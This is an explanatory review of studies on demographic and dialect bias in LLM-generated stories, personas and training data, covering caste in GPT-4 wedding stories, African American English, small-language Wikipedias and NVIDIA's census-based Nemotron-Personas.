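American names give only indirect evidence of race, whereas religious rituals indicate a character's religion more explicitly. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used rituals as evidence. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories of about 500 words on births, weddings and deaths in the Indian states of Rajasthan, Odisha, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. In half of the prompts, they asked the model to mention the main characters' caste "if and where relevant".

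Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups that originated in Hinduism but also exists among Indians of other religions. There are more than 3,000 castes and subcastes. For affirmative action, the Indian government sorts people into Scheduled Castes, which include the Dalits at the bottom of the hierarchy; Scheduled Tribes, communities outside the caste system; Other Backward Classes, disadvantaged castes in the middle; and General castes, everyone else. The researchers looked up each caste in government lists and compared the stories with figures from the 2011 census. They inferred religion from details such as Vedic chants or a mosque, and set aside the roughly 8% of stories where the religion was unclear.

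When GPT-4 wrote each story without seeing the others, the General castes dominated. Their share of the birth stories in Uttar Pradesh was 54 percentage points above their share of the population, and their share of the death stories there was 57 points above. The smallest reported excess for these two rituals was 23 points, for deaths in Tamil Nadu. Hindus, the majority in all four states, were also overrepresented in each one for every ritual. Muslims make up 14% of India's population but rarely appeared. Every wedding was between a man and a woman.

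### Asking for another story

Seth and colleagues then tested whether asking for variety would help. They gave GPT-4 the stories it had already written and asked for "another" story or "a different" one. They did not specify what should differ, because a model told to change the caste would do so.

Asking for "another" or "a different" story changed which castes appeared, but did not reliably bring their shares closer to the census figures. In Rajasthan, asking for "another" birth story moved the General castes from well above their population share to below it, while asking for "a different" one brought them close to it. In Odisha, "another" also pushed them below their share. In Uttar Pradesh, the General castes were still overrepresented by as much as 43 percentage points in birth stories after a request for variety. In wedding stories, they were still overrepresented by 26 points in Tamil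 Nadu and 22 in Uttar Pradesh.

The religious mix of characters hardly changed in three of the states. Only in Odisha did the share of Hindus fall, and followers of tribal religions, not Muslims, replaced them. These stories often called their characters "tribal" without naming a tribe. Odisha's stories also had the highest share of invented caste names, at 18.2%, compared with 2.4% in Uttar Pradesh. GPT-4 seems to have met the request for variety partly by making up communities. Such stories would count as progress in a tally of groups, although they benefit no real community.

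Seth and colleagues suspect a "winner-take-all" effect, in which a group with a small advantage in the training data dominates the output almost completely. They argue that a shortage of data can't explain the absence of Indian Muslims, because plenty of text about them exists online. But the model's output depends on the share of such text among English descriptions of, say, a wedding in Rajasthan, and nobody outside OpenAI knows that share. The researchers attribute the effect to the way models favor likely text. But they sampled at a temperature of 1, which adds no exaggeration of its own, so any exaggeration must have come from training, and post-training is a plausible cause. The study covered only one model and only English prompts.

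### Weddings between castes

GPT-4's wedding stories depicted marriages between castes far more often than they actually occur, in all four states and with every kind of prompt. The researchers had expected too few of these marriages, which many Indian families still consider taboo.

They suggest that the model may choose the bride's and groom's castes separately, as if caste played no part in the match. If *p*ᵢ is the share of group *i*, the proportion of mixed couples would then be Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). If a state's population is 30% General castes, 45% Other Backward Classes and 25% Scheduled Castes, the proportion is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 65%. Estimates made this way from each state's population roughly matched the rates in GPT-4's stories.

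GPT-4 did not draw its characters in proportion to the population, however. If 80% of them came from the General castes, 15% from Other Backward Classes and 5% from Scheduled Castes, the same formula would give only 34% mixed couples. The formula also implies that a wider mix of castes should produce more mixed couples, and the requests for variety did have that effect.

Chance pairing probably explains only part of this. Words such as "barriers", "acceptance" and "inter-caste" were typical of the wedding stories written after a request for variety, so these stories were often about caste difference. The prompt encouraged this, because a wedding where caste is "relevant" is likely to be between people of different castes.

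In these stories, love usually overcomes the objections and the families accept each other. One such story may be welcome, but a large collection of them sanitizes caste by describing a country where it rarely prevents a marriage. Most of the births and funerals in the same collection take place among the highest castes.

A larger test suggests that the stereotypes about Indian groups also persist in newer models. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan et al., 2025) tested 14 models on 85 castes, religions, regional groups and tribes. In one task, the prompt mentioned two groups and two insults without saying which insult belonged to which group. For example, the model has to write a report of a quarrel in which migrant workers from the northeast and from Jharkhand mock each other, one side for its attachment to village life and the other for lacking common sense. Some models matched the groups with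 the usual stereotypes more than 70% of the time. A model that assigned the insults at random would do so half the time.

### More women, described in the same way

Developers can change who appears in generated stories, and they seem to have done so for gender. *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025) examined biographies and personas that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B wrote for people in 63 occupations. Earlier research had found that models associated most jobs, or at least the male-dominated ones, with men. In these biographies and personas, women outnumbered men on average, even in most occupations that men dominate in reality. Plumbers, carpenters and other manual workers were an exception. GPT-3.5 and Llama never generated nonbinary people, and GPT-4o mini generated none in 35 of the occupations.

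To find out whether the portrayal had changed too, Mickel and colleagues developed a method with four steps.

1. Generate texts that specify a gender ("a doctor who is a woman") and texts that don't ("a doctor").
2. Sort the second set by gender, using pronouns and titles.
3. Find the words that distinguish women from men in each set, with a refined version of the marked-words method.
4. Compare the two sets of words, then examine the ones that differ for stereotypes.

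The comparison uses embeddings of single words. For each word typical of women in the unspecified texts, software measures the distance to the closest word typical of women in the specified texts, then averages these distances. It repeats this with the words typical of men in the specified texts and subtracts the second average from the first. If the averages were 0.30 and 0.45, the score would be −0.15. A negative score means that the model's descriptions of women in the unspecified texts are closer to its descriptions of women in the specified texts than to those of men. If gender made no difference to the descriptions, women and men would get the same score.

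Women and men got significantly different scores in all three models. On average, the gap was wider in the newer GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o mini also placed more women in male-dominated jobs. Across occupations, words about empathy, care and appearance were mainly associated with women, as was yoga, while golf and basketball were associated with men. Words about family were more typical of men, the reverse of the usual stereotype.

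The method tests whether a difference exists, not how much it matters, so some of these differences might be too small for a reader to notice. But if a fifth of the generated women engineers are described as "compassionate" and few of the men are, tripling the number of women engineers also triples the number of compassionate ones. A company that checked only the percentage of women would record this as an improvement.

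### One kind of worker for each job

More recent models have also changed the racial mix. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 1.5 million personas in 41 occupations with US labor statistics for 2023. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium generated the personas. On average, the share of white workers was 31 percentage points lower than in the labor statistics and the share of Black workers 9 points lower, while the share of Hispanic workers was 17 points higher and that of Asian workers 12 points higher.

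In the stories from 2023, by contrast, white characters were too common. The newer models are one possible reason, but the task also differed. The prompt required the model to give each persona an ethnicity, whereas a story only needs a name. Asking for an ethnicity may itself lead a model to choose one other than white.

Personas within each occupation were more uniform than the averages suggest. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every persona the same gender. Gemini, the most varied of the four models, made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic. Mistral's share of Asian biologists was 87 percentage points too high. Each request was separate, so a model that chose the most likely person each time produced the same kind of person thousands of times. That choice makes some sense when a user wants only one biologist. But it means a group can look well represented overall while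 the models confine it to a few jobs. The Black workers who did appear in GPT-4's output were concentrated among security guards and bus drivers.

There is less evidence on how the models of 2026 respond to prompts that name no group. The AI testing company Giskard (2026) analyzed more than 650,000 stories by 23 leading models in ten languages and found over 1,500 associations between social characteristics that occurred too often. But its prompts specified one characteristic, such as a character's religion, and let the model choose the others.

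### Is the census the right target?

The audits of American stories, Indian stories and occupational personas all use population or labor figures to judge whether a group appears too rarely or too often. These figures are a convenient baseline because they are public and were not chosen to make a model look good. Developers can also design data to match them. The chip company Nvidia tries to do this by basing the imaginary people in its Nemotron-Personas collections on official statistics, but it is less clear that fiction should match such figures.

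One difficulty is choosing which population to compare the characters with. Shieh and colleagues compared characters in classroom stories with the whole American population, but schoolchildren are less white than adults, so the stories omit more minority children than the ratio suggests. For jobs, van der Linden and colleagues treat labor statistics as a description, not an ideal. A model that matched those statistics exactly would make nearly all truck drivers men. Few people would object if it wrote about women truck drivers slightly more often than the statistics imply.

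Even if generated characters matched the population, readers would seldom meet members of small groups. About 1.6% of Americans are nonbinary, according to a figure that Mickel and colleagues cite. If the same share of generated characters were nonbinary, or about one in 62, a child who read ten stories with one character each would have only a 15% chance of meeting one. Parity would still be a large improvement on the generated stories of 2023, but for every reader to find a familiar character now and then, small groups would have to appear more often than their share of the population.

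Fiction also overrepresents unusual events because they make good plots. Murder is more common in novels than in life, for example, and this is not usually considered a bias. GPT-4's many inter-caste weddings likewise need no correction when the stories are read only as fiction. But a researcher who used the stories to study Indian family life, or a developer who trained a model on them, would be relying on data in which such marriages are common and parents eventually accept them. Stories used as data should reflect the real rate of inter-caste marriage and the resistance that couples meet.

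Seth and colleagues defend a more modest aim than exact parity: minorities should appear without the user having to ask for them. A Muslim family in Uttar Pradesh can always request a story about a Muslim wedding, but a teacher who requests a wedding story for a mixed class may never get a Muslim one. To meet this standard, a model must include minorities regularly, but it could fall a few points short of their census share and still pass.

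Developers can assess how a model distributes roles without census data. However many of its students are named Maria, there is no good reason for her to struggle 37 times as often as she excels. They could bring the subordination ratio close to 1 without deciding how many Hispanic characters a story collection ought to have. But stereotypes like Dale and his dream catchers would not affect the ratio, so people still have to read the stories, preferably including members of the groups portrayed.

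## Generated text in minority dialects and languages

Generated text can misrepresent a group through its grammar as well as its characters and plots. Most research on this is about African American English, which more than 30 million people speak. Not all African Americans speak it, and many speakers switch between it and mainstream English, the variety that American schools and employers expect.

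African American English has consistent rules, so someone who inserts "be" or drops "is" at random is not speaking the dialect. One rule is habitual "be", which marks a repeated action, so "he be working" means that he works regularly, not that he is working now. Another is copula deletion, in which speakers leave out a form of "to be", as in "she fun".

### The dialect in training data

In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues searched 12 public collections of mostly English text that developers use to train models, using samples of the four largest. They used a program trained on tweets to estimate how likely each document was to be in African American English, and counted the documents for which this was the most likely variety.

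The dialect's share of documents was 0.007% in the RedPajama collection and 0.18% in its lightly filtered successor, RedPajama-v2. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, it was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000. Speakers make up nearly a tenth of the US population, but many avoid the dialect outside personal settings, so even a perfectly representative sample of the web would contain much less than 10%, though nobody knows how much less.

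Three native speakers with a background in linguistics then judged 1,054 of the texts that the program had labeled as being in the dialect in C4, a large collection of web pages. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts labeled with 50% to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those labeled with over 90% confidence. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne. The true share may therefore be even lower than the program's estimate, although a program trained on tweets probably also missed some documents in the dialect.

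Of the texts that did have features of the dialect, the judges thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these were advertisements from companies' social media accounts, including one that read "Ball out by clicking the link below". Others were forum posts that exaggerated the dialect. Such judgments are fallible. In an earlier study, judges considered 21% of human-written texts in the dialect unnatural or machine-made.

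About 12% of the documents the program found in C4 shared a sequence of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are an important part of Black culture, but they differ from how people talk to their friends or to a chatbot. The judges considered 24.5% of the texts stereotypical and 28.9% inappropriate for a model to write. But they rarely agreed on which texts these were, and their agreement about stereotypes was no better than chance.

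### How filters treat the dialect

Some of the filters that developers apply to web text before training remove a far larger share of African American English than of other English. The makers of C4 deleted every page containing a word from a list of forbidden terms. According to the counts in *Data Caricatures*, this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a program had labeled as African American English. The filter removed many stereotypical and offensive texts, as intended, but it also changed the grammar of what remained, making copula deletion much less common relative to other features.

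More recent filters use a model to score a page's language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues tested 16 such filters on equal numbers of pages in the two varieties, and 13 were more likely to keep the mainstream pages. The pages differed in content as well as grammar, so a filter might have rejected some pages because they were lyrics or spam.

A second test used only interview transcripts, tweets and lyrics in the dialect. Eleven of the filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the tweets or lyrics. Everyday speech would therefore survive filtering fairly well, but few transcripts exist online. Deas and colleagues conclude that where developers get their text may matter more than how they filter it, and they recommend involving speakers of the dialect in choosing the sources.

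### How models continue a speaker's text

A model trained on such data may switch to mainstream English even when the user writes in the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests this on six models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi-4. The researchers took 17,479 tweets in the dialect, had Gemini 3 Flash translate them into mainstream English, and split both versions into an opening and a continuation. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, the models chose between "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". Five of the six preferred the second.

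One of the study's measures is perplexity, which indicates how surprising a model finds a text. For a continuation of *n* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token after reading everything before it. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

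The researchers calculated perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability, for all four combinations of opening and continuation. All six models had lower perplexity on the mainstream continuation after either opening. A model that followed the writer's dialect would have lower perplexity on the dialect continuation after a dialect opening. In a test on 2,000 of the tweets, Phi-4 had a perplexity of 123.9 on dialect continuations and 26.7 on mainstream ones.

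That gap probably overstates the effect of dialect. People wrote the dialect continuations as tweets, with unusual spellings and slang, while a language model wrote the mainstream ones. Machine-written text tends to be easy for models to predict, so some of the gap might remain even if both versions were in the same dialect.

In another test, the models chose which of the two continuations was better, the dialect one or the mainstream one. Phi-4 chose the mainstream continuation nearly 90% of the time after a mainstream opening and 59.9% of the time after a dialect opening. The continuations were the same in both cases, so the writer's dialect did affect Phi-4's choices, but the model still chose mainstream English more often. Gemma 3 chose the dialect continuation 63.4% of the time after a dialect opening, but only 42.9% of the time in the separate test on 2,000 tweets, so its preference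 is unclear. In all six models, the preference for mainstream English was strongest in sentences with features such as negative concord, in which several negatives express a single negation ("ain't nobody").

When the models labeled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral, 15% to 53% of the tweets, depending on the model, also got a different label in mainstream English than in the dialect. To check whether translation errors caused this, the researchers translated the tweets back into the dialect and kept only those that got the same label as the original. Of these, 13% to 48% still got a different label in mainstream English. A developer who uses such a model to label training data would therefore get different labels for some messages depending on their dialect.

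The researchers reduced the models' preference for mainstream English without retraining them. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on the two dialects and added it to that activity as the model ran. When a text opened in dialect, the adjusted models chose the continuation in the same dialect 18 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Three native speakers on the research team also judged continuations that the models wrote themselves, and flagged 5.1% of those from the adjusted models as exaggerated, compared with 35.2% from the original models.

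### Features at the wrong rate

A model that does write in the dialect may use its features too often or too rarely. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared text from three older models with interviews of 272 native speakers and about 110,000 tweets. Each model generated 1,000 interviews and a large collection of tweets. The table shows how often two features occurred per 10,000 sentences.

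| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be", interviews | 29.7 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Habitual "be", tweets | 44.1 | 35.8 | 4.3 | 87.9 |
| "Ain't", interviews | 85.2 | 253.9 | 159.4 | 0.7 |
| "Ain't", tweets | 242.3 | 201.8 | 880.5 | 116.3 |

The models overused some dialect features and underused others. In tweets, Llama 3 used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did but hardly used habitual "be". GPT-4o mini used habitual "be" about twice as often as people did.

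The figures for "ain't" are more reliable than those for habitual "be", because software can easily find a single word. The detector for habitual "be" was 99% accurate on a small hand-checked sample, but the feature is rare, and a program that never detected it would still be right about 99.7% of the interview sentences.

Dunlap and McCoy also examined which subjects appeared with each feature. In the interviews, people were more likely to use habitual "be" after "everybody" than after any other common subject, but no model ever used it after "everybody". This is weaker evidence of misuse than it seems, because the rate in the table implies that Gemma 2 used habitual "be" only about 29 times in all its interviews.

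The prompts may explain some of the shortfall. The tweet prompt asked for African American Vernacular English, another name for the dialect. The interview prompt didn't mention dialect and asked the model to speak naturally as an African American from a particular city, which could be why GPT-4o mini almost never used "ain't" in interviews. Even so, the generated interviews often contained stereotypes, with stories about single-parent homes, drug dealers on street corners, and basketball as an escape.

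### Recognizing the dialect without using it

Language models may have learned more about African American English than the text they generate suggests. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever gave 100 excerpts from recorded conversations to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. All the interviewers were African Americans who knew the person they interviewed well, because people often switch to mainstream English with strangers.

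The models first had to detect five features, including habitual "be" and copula deletion. Gemini, set to reason before answering, scored highest, with an F1 of 0.91 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of real cases the model found.

The models then wrote the next turn in each conversation 50 times. The prompt did not mention dialect, but it included a one-line summary of what the speaker should say. At least one of the five features appeared in 7.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's turns, 7.1% of Gemini's turns without reasoning, and 5.0% of Gemini's turns with reasoning. Of the real speakers' turns, 14% had at least one feature, but there were only 100 of these turns, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 8%. The summaries may also have steered the models toward mainstream English, because the printed example is written in it.

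Gemini with reasoning was the best at recognizing the dialect and the least likely to use it. De Timmerman and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason on mathematics and code, which are mostly written in standard English, may make it less likely to write in other varieties. These three studies tested only models released before 2026, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

### Why synthetic dialect is a weak test

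Researchers often test models on dialect text that software produced from mainstream English. Some use programs that apply grammatical rules, such as deleting "is" in certain positions, and others ask a language model to rewrite the text. De Timmerman and colleagues cite an experiment on reasoning problems in which rule-based changes lowered models' scores considerably less than rewrites by speakers of the dialect. A rule changes only the grammar it covers and keeps the original's mainstream vocabulary and phrasing, so the text remains easier for a model than a speaker's rewrite.

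Using a language model to rewrite the text can also distort the dialect. A model that represents the dialect mainly with "ain't" will produce a test full of "ain't", and similar models may then do well on that test without understanding real speakers. The corpus in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* largely avoids this by starting with real tweets. It also contains machine translations into mainstream English and back into the dialect, but people wrote the dialect openings that the models had to continue. Tweets can be stylized in ways that ordinary conversation isn't, so De Timmerman and colleagues used recorded speech.

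### Should a model write in the dialect?

Speakers of African American English disagree about whether they want models to write in it. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans what they would want in seven situations. Most preferred mainstream English or the option to switch between it and African American English. They favored mainstream English for email and were more open to the dialect in casual settings. For text messages, more of them accepted a system that automatically adapts to the user.

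Another 228 Black Americans rated continuations of real interviews and tweets without knowing which were real and which GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral had generated. The models had first seen two to five authentic examples. On a scale from −2 to +2, the raters gave GPT-4o mini's interview answers 1.01 for sounding like something a Black American would say and the real answers 0.39. For containing features of the dialect, the scores were 1.18 and 0.18. Sandoval and colleagues take this as evidence that models can write authentic dialect, but they acknowledge that some speakers might find so many features excessive.

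On average, raters didn't find most of the generated text mocking. The exception was Llama 3's tweets, which scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for real tweets. Some individual passages also failed. For example, Mixtral wrote one that spelled "I" as "ah" and ended with "ya dig?", and a rater strongly agreed that it sounded like someone making fun of Black Americans.

Other studies have found less enthusiasm. De Timmerman and colleagues cite one in which African American users felt alienated by writing tools both when the tools failed to recognize the dialect and when they imitated it. In another, speakers gave lower ratings to chatbots that used more features of the dialect. Deas and colleagues point out that a model can understand a dialect without writing in it. Dunlap and McCoy worry that companies could profit from imitating Black speech and art without crediting or paying anyone.

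People also disagree about who should choose the dialect a model uses. Many of Sandoval and colleagues' participants wanted to choose it themselves. De Timmerman and colleagues argue that models should adapt without being told, because otherwise speakers of minority dialects have to do extra work to get equal treatment. But automatic adaptation could produce the unrequested imitation that some speakers dislike. A model that understands the dialect but answers in mainstream English until a user asks for something else would avoid that, though users would still have to make the extra request.

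### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

In languages with very little text online, poor machine-generated writing can become a large part of the public record. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, September 2025) describes one such case. When Kenneth Wehr took over management of the Greenlandic Wikipedia four years earlier, one article gave Canada's population as 41, and he began by deleting almost everything on the site.

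Wikimedia's language committee has since accepted a proposal to close the edition. In a comment reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee noted that Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers but that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translation programs, and later tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that the committee feared could misrepresent the language. The shortage of contributors, the edition's basic weakness, predates the newer AI tools. Those tools made it easier for people who did not know Greenlandic to add articles, and few readers could correct them.

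Other small Wikipedia editions have similar problems. Volunteers working on four African languages told MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of the longer pages in the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, contained passages produced this way.

The "doom spiral" in the headline is a feedback loop. Developers train translation programs on Wikipedia because they have little other text in these languages, the programs learn its errors, and people paste the resulting translations into more articles. Repeated training on generated text can cause the loss of rare forms, and this loop can also introduce new errors into a language. The figures show how much machine translation has entered these editions, but not how much it has harmed later models.

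### Audit scores and usefulness in training

A language model can filter training data by checking each example and keeping only the best. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) tested whether this filtering helps in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. A Qwen model generated examples for two tasks, identifying the topic of a news story and identifying the sentiment of a text. A larger Qwen model judged whether each example was good and had the right label.

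For each task and language, the researchers used five methods to select 64 examples each from the same pool. They trained a small classifier on each set plus 64 real examples, and tested it on real text. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all labels.

| Selection method | Share of labels judged correct | Macro-F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Strict checks, then ranking (CoSDA-V2) | 0.904 | 0.163 |
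| Highest judged quality (AlpaGasus) | 0.890 | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and diversity (DEITA) | 0.869 | 0.128 |
| Strict checks, then random choice (CoSDA-EQ) | 0.836 | 0.133 |
| First 64 examples generated | 0.767 | 0.167 |

The method with the most correct labels ranked third in training, and the one with no quality check ranked second. Across the five methods, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.10, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. When the researchers calculated it separately for each of the eight combinations of task and language, the average was 0.04, with individual results ranging from strongly positive to negative.

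The strict checks may have removed examples the classifier needed, especially in Amharic. In one check, the generator edits an example so that its label should change, and another model is tested on whether it detects the change. Only 33% of the Amharic examples passed, compared with 53% to 59% in the other languages. On Amharic news, the method with the cleanest labels scored 0.105, while simply keeping the first 64 examples scored 0.286. As with African American English, automatic quality checks may remove the most text in the language varieties that models handle least well.

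However, the classifiers were so poor that the results may be mostly noise. If three labels are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same one has a macro-F1 of 0.167, about the same as several averages in the table. In three of the eight combinations, nearly all the classifiers got identical scores. Without those three, the correlation between correct labels and performance rose to 0.50, although the method with the cleanest labels still did worse than AlpaGasus. The researchers also used only one random seed. The study therefore shows that a good audit score is not enough to prove that data will be useful, but it does not show that such scores are worthless.

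The audit scores are uncertain too, because no speaker of the four languages checked the generated text. Ha Xuan and colleagues recommend that speakers review such examples before anyone deploys them, especially those about political news.

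## Nemotron-Personas: census-based imaginary citizens used to train models

When language models choose who appears in a story or holds a job, they tend to choose the same few kinds of people. For its Nemotron-Personas collection, the chip company NVIDIA makes most of these choices with software that draws each imaginary person's age, sex, home, education and job from official statistics. A language model then writes descriptions of that person.

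NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, a June 2026 note for developers, reports about 53 million personas from seven countries. By August the collection had grown to ten regional datasets in 15 language or script editions, according to *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026). Each persona is a description, and one imaginary person can have several, so there are far fewer people than personas. In the US set, for example, six million personas describe one million imaginary Americans, each written about separately as a worker, a cook, a traveler and so on.

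Anyone may train a model on the personas, and NVIDIA uses them for its own Nemotron models. The company joined US records into very long training texts for Nemotron 3 Super. To teach that model to use software tools, the company had one language model play a user with a persona from the US set and another play the assistant. It also used personas as characters in logic problems and as the imagined senders of sensitive requests that a model should learn to refuse.

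Other developers have adopted the collection. According to Greco and colleagues, the research institute Ai2 used the US personas to generate about 220,000 instruction examples for each training mixture of its Olmo 3 Think models. The Japanese company NTT DATA expanded 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and its model's accuracy on questions rose from 15.3% to 79.3%. Such results measure task performance and give little information about how the personas portray people.

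### How NVIDIA makes a persona

The process has four stages.

1. Software draws a score for each of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Each score falls into one of five bands, and each band has a ready-made description. Someone who scores 65 or more on openness is "Highly imaginative and intellectually curious".
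2. A probabilistic graphical model draws the demographic record. This is a statistical model that stores which attributes depend on which others, so it can make widowhood more likely at 80 than at 30. NVIDIA's example of what happens without one is a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years.
3. A language model receives the record, the person's name and the personality descriptions, and writes the person's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies.
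4. A second request to a language model turns this material into as many as nine final descriptions, on subjects such as work, money, health, sport and food.

According to NVIDIA, the first stage does not use sex or background, so no group starts out more agreeable or conscientious than another. The later stages depend more on the language model's judgment. In the third, NVIDIA tells the model to "avoid stereotypes while acknowledging cultural influences". In the fourth, it tells the model to use the person's name, consider their age, and convey cultural heritage through practices and traditions without ever mentioning it directly.

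That rule would prevent an opening such as "As an African American woman", but it may encourage subtler stereotypes. Several of the words that gave away generated Hispanic and Asian personas in *A Tale of Two Identities*, such as "arroz" and "kimchi", name foods. A traditional dish is the obvious choice when a description of someone's cooking has to suggest their heritage without naming it.

### Who is missing from the records

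The public Indian set has three million records: one million in English and one million in each of two scripts for Hindi. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_IN)* lists what the company left out: separate fields for names, religion and address, and descriptions of each person's religious life, finances and health, which it considers mainly relevant to business customers. NVIDIA presents the set as representative of India's religions, but without a religion field, users of the public version can't easily check whether it has the right share of Muslims.

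An extended version of the dataset includes religion but has no field for caste, although NVIDIA based the set on India's 2011 census, which counts Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. Without a caste field, nobody can readily tell whether the personas overrepresent the highest castes, as Seth and colleagues found GPT-4's stories do.

Sometimes the official statistics themselves omit a group. NVIDIA explains in *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale*, its documentation for the Korean set, that Korea publishes no comprehensive statistics on gender as distinct from biological sex. The persona records therefore have no category for nonbinary people and can't show whether anyone is transgender.

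### The case for official statistics

NVIDIA argues that a model trained on data with an unrepresentative mix of people will inherit biases from it, and that drawing the people from official statistics corrects the mix before the language model writes anything. It also expects more variety, because a model asked for 10,000 customer questions will write questions from the same few kinds of customer, whereas a pipeline that supplies a different person each time, such as a 62-year-old retired electrician in Pittsburgh, makes the model cover more of the population. Greco and colleagues add that official statistics reduce skew and make it easier to include uncommon groups deliberately.

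Good evidence supports part of this. Greco and colleagues report that a language model alone failed to reproduce the age distribution of Americans or how education varies with place and sex. Drawing each person's sex from a statistical model also avoids the single-gender occupations that van der Linden and colleagues found.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, independently checked the Korean set's combinations of sex, age group and province. They added up the absolute differences between the set's share and the official share for all 204 combinations and halved the sum. The result is the largest possible error in the share of any subgroup defined by these three attributes. Compared with the resident register for April 2026, this error was 1.81 percentage points. It would have been 5.2 points if NVIDIA had matched the separate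 totals for sex, age group and province but ignored how the attributes go together.

The error also depended on which official figures Song and Hong used. Among the 2024 statistics, the personas were closest to the census count of Korean nationals, with an error of 0.56 points, and furthest from the count that includes foreign residents, with an error of 1.42 points. Song and Hong warn that the closest match may not be the source NVIDIA used. If it is, the personas leave out the 1.9 million foreign residents who make up 4.3% of the country's adults, and a near-perfect match with the figures for nationals would not reveal the omission.

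Greco and colleagues also acknowledge that a balanced set of personas may still lead to unbalanced training examples, because automatic checks can remove rare or dialect-specific ones. This resembles the filtering of African American English.

### Why correct totals can hide wrong combinations

A hypothetical population of 1,000 people has 500 women and 100 welders, and only 5 of the welders are women. If a program assigns sex and occupation separately, each welder has a 50% chance of being a woman, so about 50 will be women.

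| | Real population | Separate assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Women who are welders | 5 | 50 |
| Men who are welders | 95 | 50 |
| Women in other jobs | 495 | 450 |
| Men in other jobs | 405 | 450 |

Both populations have 500 women and 100 welders, so comparing only the totals reveals nothing wrong. Cramér's V, the measure of association that Cao and colleagues used on generated profiles, detects the difference. For the real population, the calculation has three steps.

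1. Find the count each cell would have if sex and occupation were unrelated. These are the numbers in the right-hand column.
2. Square the difference between the real and expected counts, divide it by the expected count, and add up the results. Each cell differs by 45, so the sum, called χ², is 2025/50 + 2025/50 + 2025/450 + 2025/450, or 90.
3. Calculate *V* = √(χ²/(*n*(*k* − 1))), where *n* is the number of people and *k* is the number of categories of whichever attribute has fewer. Here *k* is 2, so *V* is √(90/1000), or 0.30.

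With separate assignment, the expected and actual counts are the same and *V* is 0.

*Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) turned this into a test for synthetic populations. The test divides the synthetic data's *V* by the official data's *V* and flags a problem if the result is below 0.7. Bae describes the threshold as a rule of thumb, and it is lenient. In the welding example, a synthetic population would pass with 18 women among the 100 welders, more than three times the real number, and would fail only with 19 or more.

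### The audit of the Korean personas

Bae applied the test to the million records in the Korean set, which NVIDIA released in April 2026. The share of women was within 0.06 percentage points of the official figure, and the ages also matched closely. Education was less accurate, as the set overrepresented people with bachelor's degrees by 7.1 points.

The association between sex and occupation was much too weak, at 0.209 compared with 0.362 in official data. The ratio is 0.58, so the set failed the test. To make the comparison, Bae sorted 2,120 job titles into nine official classes, first with an automatic rule and then with a manual review of 757 titles. The table shows the share of women in six of the classes.

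| Occupation | Official data | Personas, automatic sorting | Personas, manual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operators | 9.7% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Craft workers | 11.1% | 24.9% | 28.6% |
| Managers | 18.8% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| Professionals | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Elementary occupations, such as cleaning | 51.4% | 42.7% | 44.4% |
| Clerical workers | 52.8% | 40.9% | 42.0% |

The manual review raised the ratio to between 0.71 and 0.73, just above the threshold. The Korean set therefore passes or fails depending on how the auditor classifies jobs. But with either method, it has about twice as many women managers and three times as many women machine operators as it should.

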